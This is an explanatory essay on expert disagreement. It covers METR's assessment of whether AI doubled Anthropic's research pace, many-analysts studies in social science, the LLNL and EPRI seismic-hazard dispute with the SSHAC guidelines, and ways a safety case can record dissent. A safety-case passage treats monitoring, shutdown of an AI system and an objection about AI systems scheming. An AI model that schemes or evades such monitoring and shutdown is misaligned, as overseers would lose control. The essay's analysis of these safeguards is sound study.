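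Even if everyone accepted METR's estimates, whether they met the threshold would depend on its wording. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. In April 2026, Anthropic compared its progress with "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling", which a factor of 1.8 would fall short of. The July policy, as Cotra summarises it, requires overall progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause, and the same estimates would satisfy it.

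Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher productivity

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR asked what the increase implied about how much more research each person was getting done.

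Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Let β be the share of time researchers spent on it before AI, and let M be the factor by which their code output has grown. Kwa's simplest statistical model, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function, is

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β).

If AI helps only with coding, the amount of other work stays the same and research output rises by a factor of

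U = M^β.

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8.

Extra code may be of little use without more ideas and experiments to go with it, so Kwa varied how easily code can substitute for other work. U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers should have moved time away from coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they must have become far faster at it, which left a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they should have spent more time on it, so the same output implies a smaller gain in speed.

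The estimate is much more sensitive to β. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, U would be about 1.9, and if they had spent 70%, it would be about 4.3. U falls below two whenever β is less than a third. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β, and a record of code output doesn't show what β is. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers used to spend their time.

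The code may also have become wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times. Kwa combined that with the assumption that AI helps less with the most important code, and got a range of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered to write by hand because it is barely useful. One reader of Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before without finding good ones any more often.

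Kwa gave a central estimate of about 2.5 and thought the true figure was probably above two. Others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion, as stated at the top of the note.

Kwa's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's claim that its research was not yet twice as fast. Kwa estimated the output of individual researchers, while Anthropic described the pace of all its research, which also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested, in which the overall pace rises with researcher productivity to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, multiplying productivity by 2.83 would multiply the pace by 1.77, and doubling the pace would require multiplying productivity by about 3.5.

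Cotra made the same conversion in reverse, with different assumptions. Cotra started from METR's finding that the overall pace of progress had doubled and estimated that researchers must have become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now, because easy improvements run out sooner when research speeds up. So even if Anthropic proved that its researchers were exactly 3.5 times as productive, the two conversions would lead to different conclusions about whether its overall pace had doubled.

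Asking the researchers themselves has not settled the matter. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median respondent reported a fourfold increase in output. The AI safety group Redwood Research called a true fourfold gain very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By October, staff in informal polls said the best internal system made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra thought this fitted the estimate of ten surprisingly well, while METR's assessment treated it as very loose evidence. The answers also depend heavily on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

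### Who had the same evidence

Few of these disputes are pure cases of disagreement over shared data. The closest is within METR's own team, whose members worked on the same investigation but did not all reach the same conclusion. The next closest is between METR and Anthropic. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. But Anthropic could decline requests for data, and its staff had experience of the work that records could not fully convey.

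The public saw far less of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, say which of them depended on redacted material and describe some of what was missing. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers access to internal systems comparable to that of its employees. Such access can bring the evaluator's evidence closer to the developer's, but readers outside the company benefit only from what the evaluator is allowed to publish.

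Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders will always have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety work to copy and test it. Scientists who don't stand to profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. And everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies they examined.

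Anthropic replied that some details could help other developers move faster. This concern is more than commercial, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was investigating. It justifies withholding the methods behind the acceleration more than withholding evidence about its size and causes, though METR found that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

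Sharing the evidence with a smaller group might avoid some of these problems. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Cotra says that private sharing between companies has been tried and is very difficult, and it would leave out independent scientists.

Publication wouldn't necessarily bring agreement. METR published its graph of index scores, and dprkay drew different trend lines through the same points. But readers can compare the two versions and judge whether a jump at Mythos is a reasonable assumption. They can't check the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in the same way.

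## Teams given the same data in other fields

Few disputes about AI risk involve people who have exactly the same evidence. Social scientists have created this situation by giving many teams the same dataset and question. The organisers agree to publish whatever the teams find, so nobody gains by producing a striking result.

### Red cards and immigration

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 1,586 men in the top divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain. For each player, the teams had a skin-tone rating based on a photograph and a record of red cards from every referee he had met in his career.

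The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 would mean no difference between the two groups. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would have agreed on significance only about 56% of the time. Every team accounted for the number of games, but only one other variable appeared in more than half of the analyses.

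Breznau and colleagues (2022) described a larger experiment in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They asked 73 teams, with more than 160 researchers in total, to test whether immigration lowers public support for social policies. The teams received survey answers from many countries, along with immigration figures and national statistics such as income per head. Just over half of the results showed no significant link. A quarter showed that more immigration reduced support, and about a sixth showed that it increased support.

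Breznau and colleagues also recorded each team's decisions and tested how much of the spread in the numerical results those decisions explained. More than 95% of the variation remained unexplained. Because the same code run on the same data normally gives the same number, the teams' choices must have produced nearly all of the spread, but a list of those choices was not enough to predict each team's result. One likely reason is that the effect of each choice depends on the others.

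The teams' prior beliefs did not significantly predict their results in either experiment, so neither supports the idea that analysts simply find what they expect. Skill also explained little. In the red-card study, the half of the teams with more statistical expertise found a significant effect somewhat more often than the other half (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied just as much. The teams also graded one another's plans without seeing the results, and the grades were unrelated to them.

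In a smaller experiment, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021) gave seven teams two questions that published economics papers had already answered. One was whether compulsory schooling reduces teenage pregnancy. Each team built its own dataset from public records, and no two datasets matched. For example, one team counted pregnancies at age 13, while others started at 14. The records also gave Ohio's compulsory schooling age as 8 in 1944 and 18 in every other year, and one team dropped the 1944 figure while the rest kept it. The teams disagreed on whether compulsory schooling raised teenage pregnancy, lowered it or made no difference. When Huntington-Klein and colleagues applied one team's analysis to another team's data, they found that about half of the disagreement came from building the data and half from analysing it.

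The second question was whether employer health insurance discourages Americans from starting businesses. Public insurance begins at 65, so the teams compared people just below that age with people just above it. Their datasets again differed, but this time their estimates were fairly close. A comparison around a sharp cut-off probably leaves less room for judgment than one across states and decades.

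### How much of the spread is justified disagreement

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that some of the red-card teams may have disagreed because they were answering different questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that dark-skinned players are more often defenders and that defenders get more red cards. A team that ignores position measures the whole difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, while a team that adjusts for position compares players in the same position. Both could be right, and more data would not make their estimates agree. Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the red-card data with a precisely defined question and found that the results varied only within a narrow range.

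Other differences come from choices that are wrong. Whether Ohio changed its law in 1944, for example, can be checked against the statute. Poor choices are unlikely to explain most of the spread in the red-card study, because the grades teams gave one another explained little of it. But the graders saw only each team's plan, so they could have missed many errors in carrying it out.

Counting significant results also makes the teams look further apart than they were. Most of the immigration estimates were close to zero, so many teams on opposite sides of zero could have agreed that any effect was small. In the red-card study, most teams, including some whose intervals were too wide to rule out no effect, found moderately higher odds of a red card for dark-skinned players. In the dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, similar estimates also fell on opposite sides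 of a threshold.

The spread in these experiments therefore overstates justified disagreement. It is still a reason for caution when reading a single analysis, because the reader sees one team's answer and cannot tell how far the other 28 teams' answers would have been from it.

### Two earthquake studies of the same power plants

In the 1980s, two groups of experts estimated earthquake risk at the same nuclear plants and reached very different results. In 1982, the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider whether a large earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, could happen elsewhere along the east coast. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) to study the question and encouraged the nuclear industry to do its own study, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) carried out.

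Both groups estimated the seismic hazard at each plant, meaning the yearly chance that shaking there would exceed a given level. The levels that matter most for reactor safety have a yearly chance of being exceeded of between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The historical record for the eastern United States covers about 300 years, and instruments had recorded only the last 30 or 40. Regulators could not wait for the years of data that would eventually settle the matter, so both groups relied on expert judgment.

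The two studies collected it in different ways. Sobel's 1994 report for the NRC, *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, lists the experts. The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), named after a committee that later examined both studies, describes how the experts worked.

| | LLNL | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
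| Experts on where and how often earthquakes occur | 11 individuals | Six teams, each with a geologist, a seismologist and a geophysicist |
| Experts on how strongly the ground shakes | Five individuals | The project's own staff |
| Contact between experts | None in workshops; the experts answered written questionnaires | Workshops and a shared database |
| Plant sites | 69 | 56 |

The two groups ranked the plants in roughly the same order. The US Department of Energy (DOE) reported that their methods gave similar results when analysts used exactly the same inputs, so the calculations did not cause the disagreement. Cornell (1991), in *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use*, compared about 70 sites and found that the median estimates were quite similar. For sites covered by only one of the studies, DOE used a factor of 1.2 to represent the difference between the medians.

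Hanks (1997), in *Imperfect science*, reported that the means differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites. The medians were closer, though when a National Research Council panel plotted three sites, LLNL's median was well above EPRI's at two of them. The gap in the means was often much larger, and the panel asked why competent scientists with "the same or similar knowledge and data bases" had reached such different answers.

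### How one expert can move a mean

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of a given level of ground shaking as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 100,000. The median and the mean are both 3 in 100,000. If the fifth expert says 100 in 100,000 instead, the median is still 3, but the mean rises to 22, and 91% of that mean comes from the fifth expert's estimate.

LLNL paired each of its 11 earthquake experts with each of its five ground-shaking experts, making 55 pairs. One of the five, expert 5 in the reports, gave estimates well outside the range of the other four and was in 11 of the pairs. If the pairs counted equally, moving those 11 pairs' estimates to the top of the range would raise the overall median only to about the 62nd percentile of the other 44, but the mean has no such limit. DOE called the results "extremely sensitive" to expert 5, particularly for plants built on rock, and LLNL considered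 the mean a relatively poor way to compare sites.

Wide uncertainty raises a mean even when no single expert stands out. Cornell noted that experts' uncertainty about rare events often covers a factor of 100 or more. Even if that uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones on an ordinary scale. In the DOE standard's figures, the 85th percentile of EPRI's estimates was up to 3.5 times the median for moderate shaking. The ratio for LLNL, using four of its ground-shaking experts, was about twice as large. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve, the mean is 2.1 times the median when the ratio is 3.5, and 5.8 times the median when the ratio is 7. Two studies with these ratios and the same median would have means that differ by a factor of nearly three.

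The choice of study affected safety estimates for particular plants. For the Surry plant in Virginia, analysts calculated how often an earthquake would damage the reactor core. The mean was 11.6 times in 100,000 years with LLNL's hazard estimates and 2.5 times with EPRI's. For Millstone 3 in Connecticut, NRC staff got 10 times in 100,000 years with an earlier set of LLNL estimates and 0.6 times with the plant owner's estimates. In the risk study that included Surry, the NRC advised readers to compare whole distributions instead of relying on means.

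DOE needed figures for its own sites before anyone had explained why the two studies differed. Cornell recommended starting from the medians, on which the studies mostly agreed, and multiplying by a standard factor to allow for uncertainty. At sites such as Savannah River and Oak Ridge, DOE found that the resulting ground-shaking values were at or above EPRI's 85th percentile but well below LLNL's. Engineers could use these values, but the factor averaged the two groups' uncertainties and did not show which group had judged its own uncertainty better.

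### What changed when LLNL asked again

LLNL's first investigation found that the two groups had used different ground-shaking models and different minimum earthquake sizes, and that only LLNL had corrected for local soil. The National Research Council panel pointed out that this explained why the answers differed but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. LLNL later traced much of the problem to how its staff had questioned the experts.

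Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − bm,

where N is the expected number of earthquakes per year of magnitude m or above. LLNL had asked each expert for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each. Treating the two uncertainties as unrelated has a large effect at high magnitudes, as an invented example shows. Take best estimates of a = 3 and b = 1, which imply one earthquake of magnitude 4 or above every 10 years and one of magnitude 7 or above every 10,000 years. If a can be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.8 and b anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes can vary by a factor of about 25,000.

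Most of those combinations conflict with the record of small earthquakes. The combinations imply anything from four magnitude 4 earthquakes a year to one every 400 years. If the recorded rate is one every 10 years, a must be higher whenever b is higher, and the rate at magnitude 7 varies only by a factor of 16. The experts could have ruled out most of the original range with data they already had.

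In 1992 and 1993, LLNL interviewed its experts individually and showed them curves from the earthquake record. It asked how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes instead of asking for a and b. Sobel reports that the experts' uncertainty fell substantially while their preferred values hardly changed. The ground-shaking experts also gave new estimates. Together, these changes cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The new earthquake rates alone cut it by a factor of about five.

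The National Research Council panel concluded that correcting the questioning had reduced the gap from orders of magnitude to small factors, though LLNL also held a workshop on the latest ground-shaking research, which may have helped. LLNL's means remained systematically higher for the rare, strong shaking that matters most to reactor safety. Much of the original dispute came from turning opinions into probabilities badly, which LLNL could fix without data from new earthquakes, rather than from underdetermination.

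### The SSHAC guidelines

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993 to resolve the differences between the two studies. The committee decided that it would be more useful to recommend a better method than to judge which study had been correct. It published its guidelines in 1997. They define four levels of study, which rise in cost and complexity:

| Level | Who weighs the evidence | How they consult other experts |
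|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Mainly through published work |
| 2 | A small team | By contacting them directly |
| 3 | A larger team that takes joint responsibility for one result | In a series of workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams who each produce their own assessment, which a facilitator combines | In a series of workshops |

The guidelines distinguish proponents, who defend a particular theory or statistical model, from evaluators, who must consider all the proponents' cases, including those they personally reject. Resource experts supply knowledge of the data. In a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed site for a nuclear waste store in Nevada, the organisers handed out hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent" to remind people which role they were playing. The distinction is hard to maintain. In a 2004 study of ground shaking, the experts kept acting as proponents because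 nobody had made them members of the team responsible for the result.

A Level 3 study usually has three workshops. At the first, participants identify the important questions and the available data. At the second, proponents present competing models and challenge one another's. The evaluators then build a preliminary model. At the third workshop, they see which of their assumptions affect the hazard estimate most, so they can concentrate on those before finishing.

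The evaluators normally present their conclusions as a logic tree, in which each branch is a possible assumption with a weight. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the aim as capturing "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the most likely values, how belief is spread around them and how far the defensible extremes go. The evaluators do not have to reach a consensus. Evaluators who applied this method to B and C would probably keep both priors for q as branches, provided both were defensible, and would then have to justify the weights.

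SSHAC also had to decide what to do about people like expert 5. It wanted to stop a poorly supported opinion from dominating the mean, without letting anyone exclude an opinion just because they disliked its consequences. It therefore required experts to explain and defend their views to colleagues before the calculation. This should remove unusual views that rest on a misunderstanding and keep those with good evidence. The risk is that experts change their views because of social pressure rather than evidence.

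A peer-review panel provides a further check. It reviews both the science and the procedure from the start of a study, so it can raise objections while there is still time to act on them. Who the panel reports to also matters. In a Level 4 study of four Swiss nuclear plants, the regulator hired the panel, and the companies paying for the study did not follow its progress closely. When the study estimated a higher hazard than earlier studies had, the sponsor complained that the SSHAC process led to an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". The project's managers traced most of the increase to mistakes in the earlier studies, and the NRC considers the complaint refuted.

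The Swiss study also showed the limits of expert judgment. Its organisers asked a panel to estimate the properties of the ground under the plants, when measuring them would probably have been more effective. The NRC concluded that expert judgment should not replace data that someone could reasonably collect. In a later study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the experts began by listing the measurements that would reduce their uncertainty most, and DOE drilled several boreholes to make those measurements.

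The NRC has expanded the guidelines twice. The 2012 version added practical advice for Levels 3 and 4, based on 15 years of experience. The 2018 version set out five features a study needs to count as a SSHAC study, gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2, and tightened the procedure for deciding when an old study needs updating.

### Whether the results became more stable

The best evidence that structured studies give repeatable results comes from Yucca Mountain. In 1996 and again in 2008, expert panels estimated the chance that a volcano would disrupt the site. The second panel started over with 12 years of new data and better methods, but its range of estimates was very similar to the first. But the panels were not independent. Six of the eight experts in 2008 had also served in 1996, so part of the similarity may come from experts keeping their earlier views.

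Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, compared 30 earthquake hazard studies, 14 of which followed the SSHAC guidelines. The level of study had little effect on how much uncertainty the experts reported. Studies that didn't follow the guidelines varied more, but much of that variation came from two outliers.

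LLNL's revised study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, published after the new interviews, was one of the outliers. For the peak shaking expected once in 10,000 years, the study's 84th-percentile estimate was about six times its 16th. In most of the 30 studies, the ratio was between about 1.8 and 3.3. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that strict regulation and SSHAC's ideas may have made the other studies more alike.

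Two teams could report equally wide ranges around different values, so similar uncertainty doesn't guarantee similar answers. A better test would be for two independent teams to follow the guidelines for the same site at the same time. The repeat studies in this sample mostly came years apart and drew on new data or earlier work, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of learning more.

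The industry has also moved away from commissioning rival studies. The NRC, DOE and the utilities jointly sponsored a new model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, partly to avoid another split like the one between LLNL and EPRI. A shared study simplifies regulation, but it also removes the comparison that exposed the problem. If LLNL had worked alone in the 1980s, its readers might never have learned how much its means depended on expert 5 and on the way it asked about a and b.

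New evidence can still change the results substantially. The NRC's *Issue 194* describes a 1998 trial of the SSHAC method at two plants. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the level of shaking with a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded each year rose from about 0.28g in LLNL's revised study to 0.45g, while the mean hazard at Vogtle fell slightly. Investigators attributed the increase at Watts Bar mainly to a newly defined earthquake zone nearby and partly to a different ground-shaking model. Keeping the estimate at 0.28g for the sake of stability would not have made it more accurate.

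The NRC's *Generic Issue 199 (GI-199)* (2010) compared newer hazard estimates with those of the two original groups, EPRI's from 1989 and LLNL's from 1994. At a number of plants, the newer estimates were substantially higher than both. If a regulator had settled the old dispute by choosing either study or averaging the two, they would have underestimated the hazard at those plants relative to the newer estimates.

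## How a safety case or evaluation report should treat the disagreement

Choosing one of the old earthquake studies or averaging the two would not have protected a regulator from surprises. When AI risk assessors disagree, someone writing a safety case can choose one assessment, combine the assessors' opinions into one figure, publish a range, use a deliberately pessimistic bound, or record the dissent as an open objection and look for a test that would answer it.

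How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose, as a further invented example, that releasing the AI system is worth 1 − 200R, where R is the risk per input. A system that never failed would be worth 1, and withholding it is worth 0, so release pays only if R is below 0.005. After 10,000 clean passes on familiar inputs, the three assessors would decide as follows:

| Assessor | Expected R | Expected value of release | Decision |
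|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.98 | Release |
| B | 0.0021 | 0.58 | Release |
| C | 0.0101 | −1.02 | Withhold |

A and B disagree about the risk by a factor of 21, but both would release the system, so nobody has to settle their dispute before making that decision. B and C differ by a factor of only about five, but B would release the system and C would not.

### One combined figure

A single figure is the easiest thing to act on. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman saying at a conference in 1988, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In the invented case, the value of release falls linearly as R rises, so a single expected risk is enough for the calculation.

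The difficulty is combining three assessors' estimates into that figure. The arithmetic mean of their expected risks is about 0.0041, and the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is about 0.0013. Both are below 0.005, so either would support release. But if each failure did twice as much harm, the value of release would be 1 − 400R, which is positive only when R is below 0.0025. Someone using the arithmetic mean would then withhold the system, while someone using the geometric mean would release it.

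Each rule depends on an assumption about why the assessors disagree. The arithmetic mean makes sense if exactly one of them is right about q, the failure rate on unfamiliar inputs, and each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean suits noisy measurements of a single quantity, where a figure ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. Nobody has measured q, so the arithmetic mean is easier to defend here.

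The geometric mean also changes with tests that have no bearing on the dispute. A million clean passes on familiar inputs would reduce A's estimate to almost nothing, which would lower the geometric mean from 0.0013 to about 0.0003 even though nobody would have learned anything about unfamiliar inputs. The arithmetic mean would barely move, from 0.0041 to 0.0040.

Equal weights are a further assumption. Giving C more than about 43% of the weight, and splitting the rest equally between A and B, raises the arithmetic mean above 0.005 and reverses the decision.

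Several dozen groups run climate models, and no agreed test identifies the best one, so researchers usually combine the results from whichever groups take part. Averaging is commonly defended as more accurate than the typical model, which Manski notes may reflect only the algebra of squared errors that Eaton and colleagues used. The average can still be less accurate than some of the forecasts in it. If the true risk were 0.0021, B would be exactly right and the arithmetic mean would be about twice the true figure.

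### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case usually needs both an estimate of R and a degree of confidence in a claim such as "R is below 0.005". After the 10,000 passes, A is almost certain of that claim, B gives it about 92% and C about 25%, for an average of 72%. A developer who required 95% confidence would withhold the system, even though the average expected risk favours release.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate a confidence figure for a real template. It was an inability case, which argues that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, in this case by helping people carry out cyberattacks. They expanded the part about novel attacks with a hypothetical claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims supported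 it:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

Four further assumptions connected these claims to their evidence and to the seven-day limit, making seven components in all. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% given their evidence, and assigned figures to the four assumptions too. Multiplying all seven gave an overall confidence of about 20%, which is right if the components are independent. They also calculated the minimum confidence that holds however the doubts are related, by subtracting the total doubt from 100%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so this minimum was zero.

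The two rules give closer results when every component is very likely to be true. To reach 95% confidence overall, each of the seven would need a probability of about 99.3% under either rule. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and a more thorough one can score lower because every uncertain assumption it lists reduces the total, even though leaving the assumption out would not make the AI system safer.

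Many of the probabilities concern future conduct, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates reproducible with the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

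As a test, the panel first forecast the answers to 100 questions whose outcomes were already known. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the forecasts on the website Metaculus, meaning closer to how often the events happened. The panel then estimated how likely eight objections to the cyberattack case were to hold up. It gave a 67% chance to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down, 19% to the objection about AI systems scheming, and 62–73% to the other six. Across ten runs of the process, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

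Repeatability is useful, but it doesn't show that an answer is right. Fifty copies of one AI system have the same training, so their agreement is closer to one assessor's opinion than to fifty. If that training gave the system a prior like C's, every run would give an answer like C's, and B would have no more reason to accept it than before.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but thought that trying could improve a safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, are more sceptical. They say that the absolute values mean little and are best used to compare versions of an argument. In separate interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

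### A range, and two rules for acting on it

An author can publish a range instead of choosing between the assessors. With no assumption about q, R ranges from roughly 0, if the system never fails on unfamiliar inputs, to 0.02, if it always does. Readers can then judge how seriously to take each end and what they would have to believe to narrow the range.

A decision-maker who is given a range also needs a rule for choosing an action. Manski discusses two rules for people who can't defend a single prior. One is maximin, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. Release is worth −3 if R is 0.02, while withholding is always worth 0, so a decision-maker using maximin would withhold the system.

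The minimax-regret rule instead minimises the greatest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available action. Full release would be 3 worse than withholding if R is 0.02, and withholding would be 1 worse than full release if R is 0. If those were the only options, this rule would also lead to withholding.

A developer may be able to release the system to only some users, though. With a share s of users, the regret is 3s if R is 0.02 and 1 − s if R is 0. Raising s increases one and lowers the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

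3s = 1 − s, so s = 1/4.

Releasing the system to a quarter of users limits the maximum regret to 0.75. Manski argues for splitting users this way because it balances two possible errors, releasing a dangerous system and withholding a safe one, and reduces the loss from each.

His calculation assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else, which is reasonable for many medicines. But an AI system that helped one user build a weapon could harm people who had never used it, and a release to a quarter of users might include that user. For harms of this kind, cutting the number of users by three quarters may reduce the risk by much less than three quarters.

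The answer also depends on the ends of the range. If the author used A's and C's estimates, 0.0001 and 0.0101, the minimax-regret rule would favour release to about half of users. That range would show only where three people's opinions happened to lie, though it would look more reasonable than 0 to 0.02 because nobody in the dispute thinks the system fails on every unfamiliar input. If all three agreed that q is no higher than 0.2, R would stay below 0.005 and both rules would favour full release.

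Hausman's objection still has some force, because a wide range can be hard to use. Manski examines three possible defences of giving a single figure that the evidence doesn't support:

- The public cannot cope with uncertainty. Manski finds that people vary widely in how they deal with it, so this is not a general reason to hide it.
- A single figure makes decisions simpler. It does, but the decisions may be worse if the figure is not credible.
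- A shared figure helps people coordinate. Manski sees this as similar to the argument from simplicity and gives it only limited weight.

The Congressional Budget Office forecasts what proposed US laws will cost. In 2017 it predicted that a health bill would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years, and expressed its uncertainty only in words. Manski proposes that the office publish a low and a high figure and, if it must also give a single figure, use a stated convention to choose one between them. His proposal would also suit AI assessors.

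### Inductive risk and who sets the threshold

An ethical argument also supports leaving the final judgment to someone else. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis "inductive risk." Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas gives the example of research on dioxin toxicity, where too many false positives would lead to overregulation and too many false negatives to underregulation.

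An assessor who writes that an AI system is "safe enough" makes a value judgment on behalf of everyone who could be harmed or helped. But Manski argues that scientists need not accept one hypothesis and reject the rest. They can report every possibility that the data and credible assumptions allow, and leave society to decide how to value the outcomes.

In the invented case, the assessors would supply the range for R, and someone with the authority to decide would set the 200 in 1 − 200R. If that person thought each failure did only a quarter as much harm, release would be worth 1 − 50R. That value is never negative when R is between 0 and 0.02, so the dispute over q would no longer affect the decision.

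Someone still has to decide which assumptions are credible enough to narrow the range, and a mistake there can also hurt people. But readers can challenge an assumption more easily when the report states it than when the report just calls the system "safe".

### A deliberately conservative bound

Some assessors can defend one statement about a failure rate but not a complete prior. Software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor commits to the statement, and the analyst finds the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with it.

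Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that q is at most y. The worst prior puts all of that confidence on q being exactly y, and the remaining x on q being 1, so that the system always fails. The expected value of q is then

x + y − xy.

B's full prior implies 90% confidence that q is at most about 0.23. If B defends only that statement, the upper bound on the expected value of q is about 0.30, three times B's own estimate. The corresponding bound on expected R is 0.0062, so B would now withhold the system. Choosing a different confidence level wouldn't change that decision, because 90% gives B the lowest bound.

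The method's main attraction is that nobody has to defend the detailed shape of a prior. A critic who thinks Beta(1,9) is arbitrary might still accept B's 90% statement. If that statement is sound, any error in the bound will be on the pessimistic side, which many people would prefer in a safety case.

But the three assessors would still choose different statements. The best bound C could get for expected R is 0.0151. A's revised prior, which puts 99% of its weight on q equalling p, would support 99% confidence that q is at most 0.001, giving a bound of about 0.0003. The two bounds would differ by a factor of nearly 50. All three assessors could accept C's statement, but the resulting bound would be more pessimistic than even C's own estimate.

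Caution also has drawbacks. Under B's own prior, withholding the system gives up an expected benefit of 0.58. An author who makes a pessimistic choice at every step can also end up with a useless bound. Barrett and colleagues, for example, got a minimum confidence of zero when they added up the doubts.

### Recording the dissent as a defeater

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, treats a serious objection as part of the case. The developer first makes a positive argument for safety. Challengers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some step in the argument. The developer lists any remaining doubts and decides whether they are small enough to accept.

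Defeaters come in three kinds. Applied to the invented system, they would look like this:

| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Someone shows that R is above 0.005 |
| Undermining | The evidence | The scoring program recorded some failures as passes |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | All 10,000 test prompts were familiar, so the results say nothing direct about q |

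C's objection is undercutting. C accepts the test results and the way B and A analyse familiar inputs, but denies that these can support a claim about all inputs. Classifying the objection correctly makes it obvious that more results of the same kind cannot answer it.

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported until someone has resolved every defeater against it, and so does every claim that depends on it. If investigation shows that a defeater is wrong, the argument stands. If the defeater is right, the developer must change the AI system or the argument, or accept what remains as a residual doubt. The method's greatest strength is that a developer who follows it cannot finish the safety case without dealing with C's dissent, which an average can hide.

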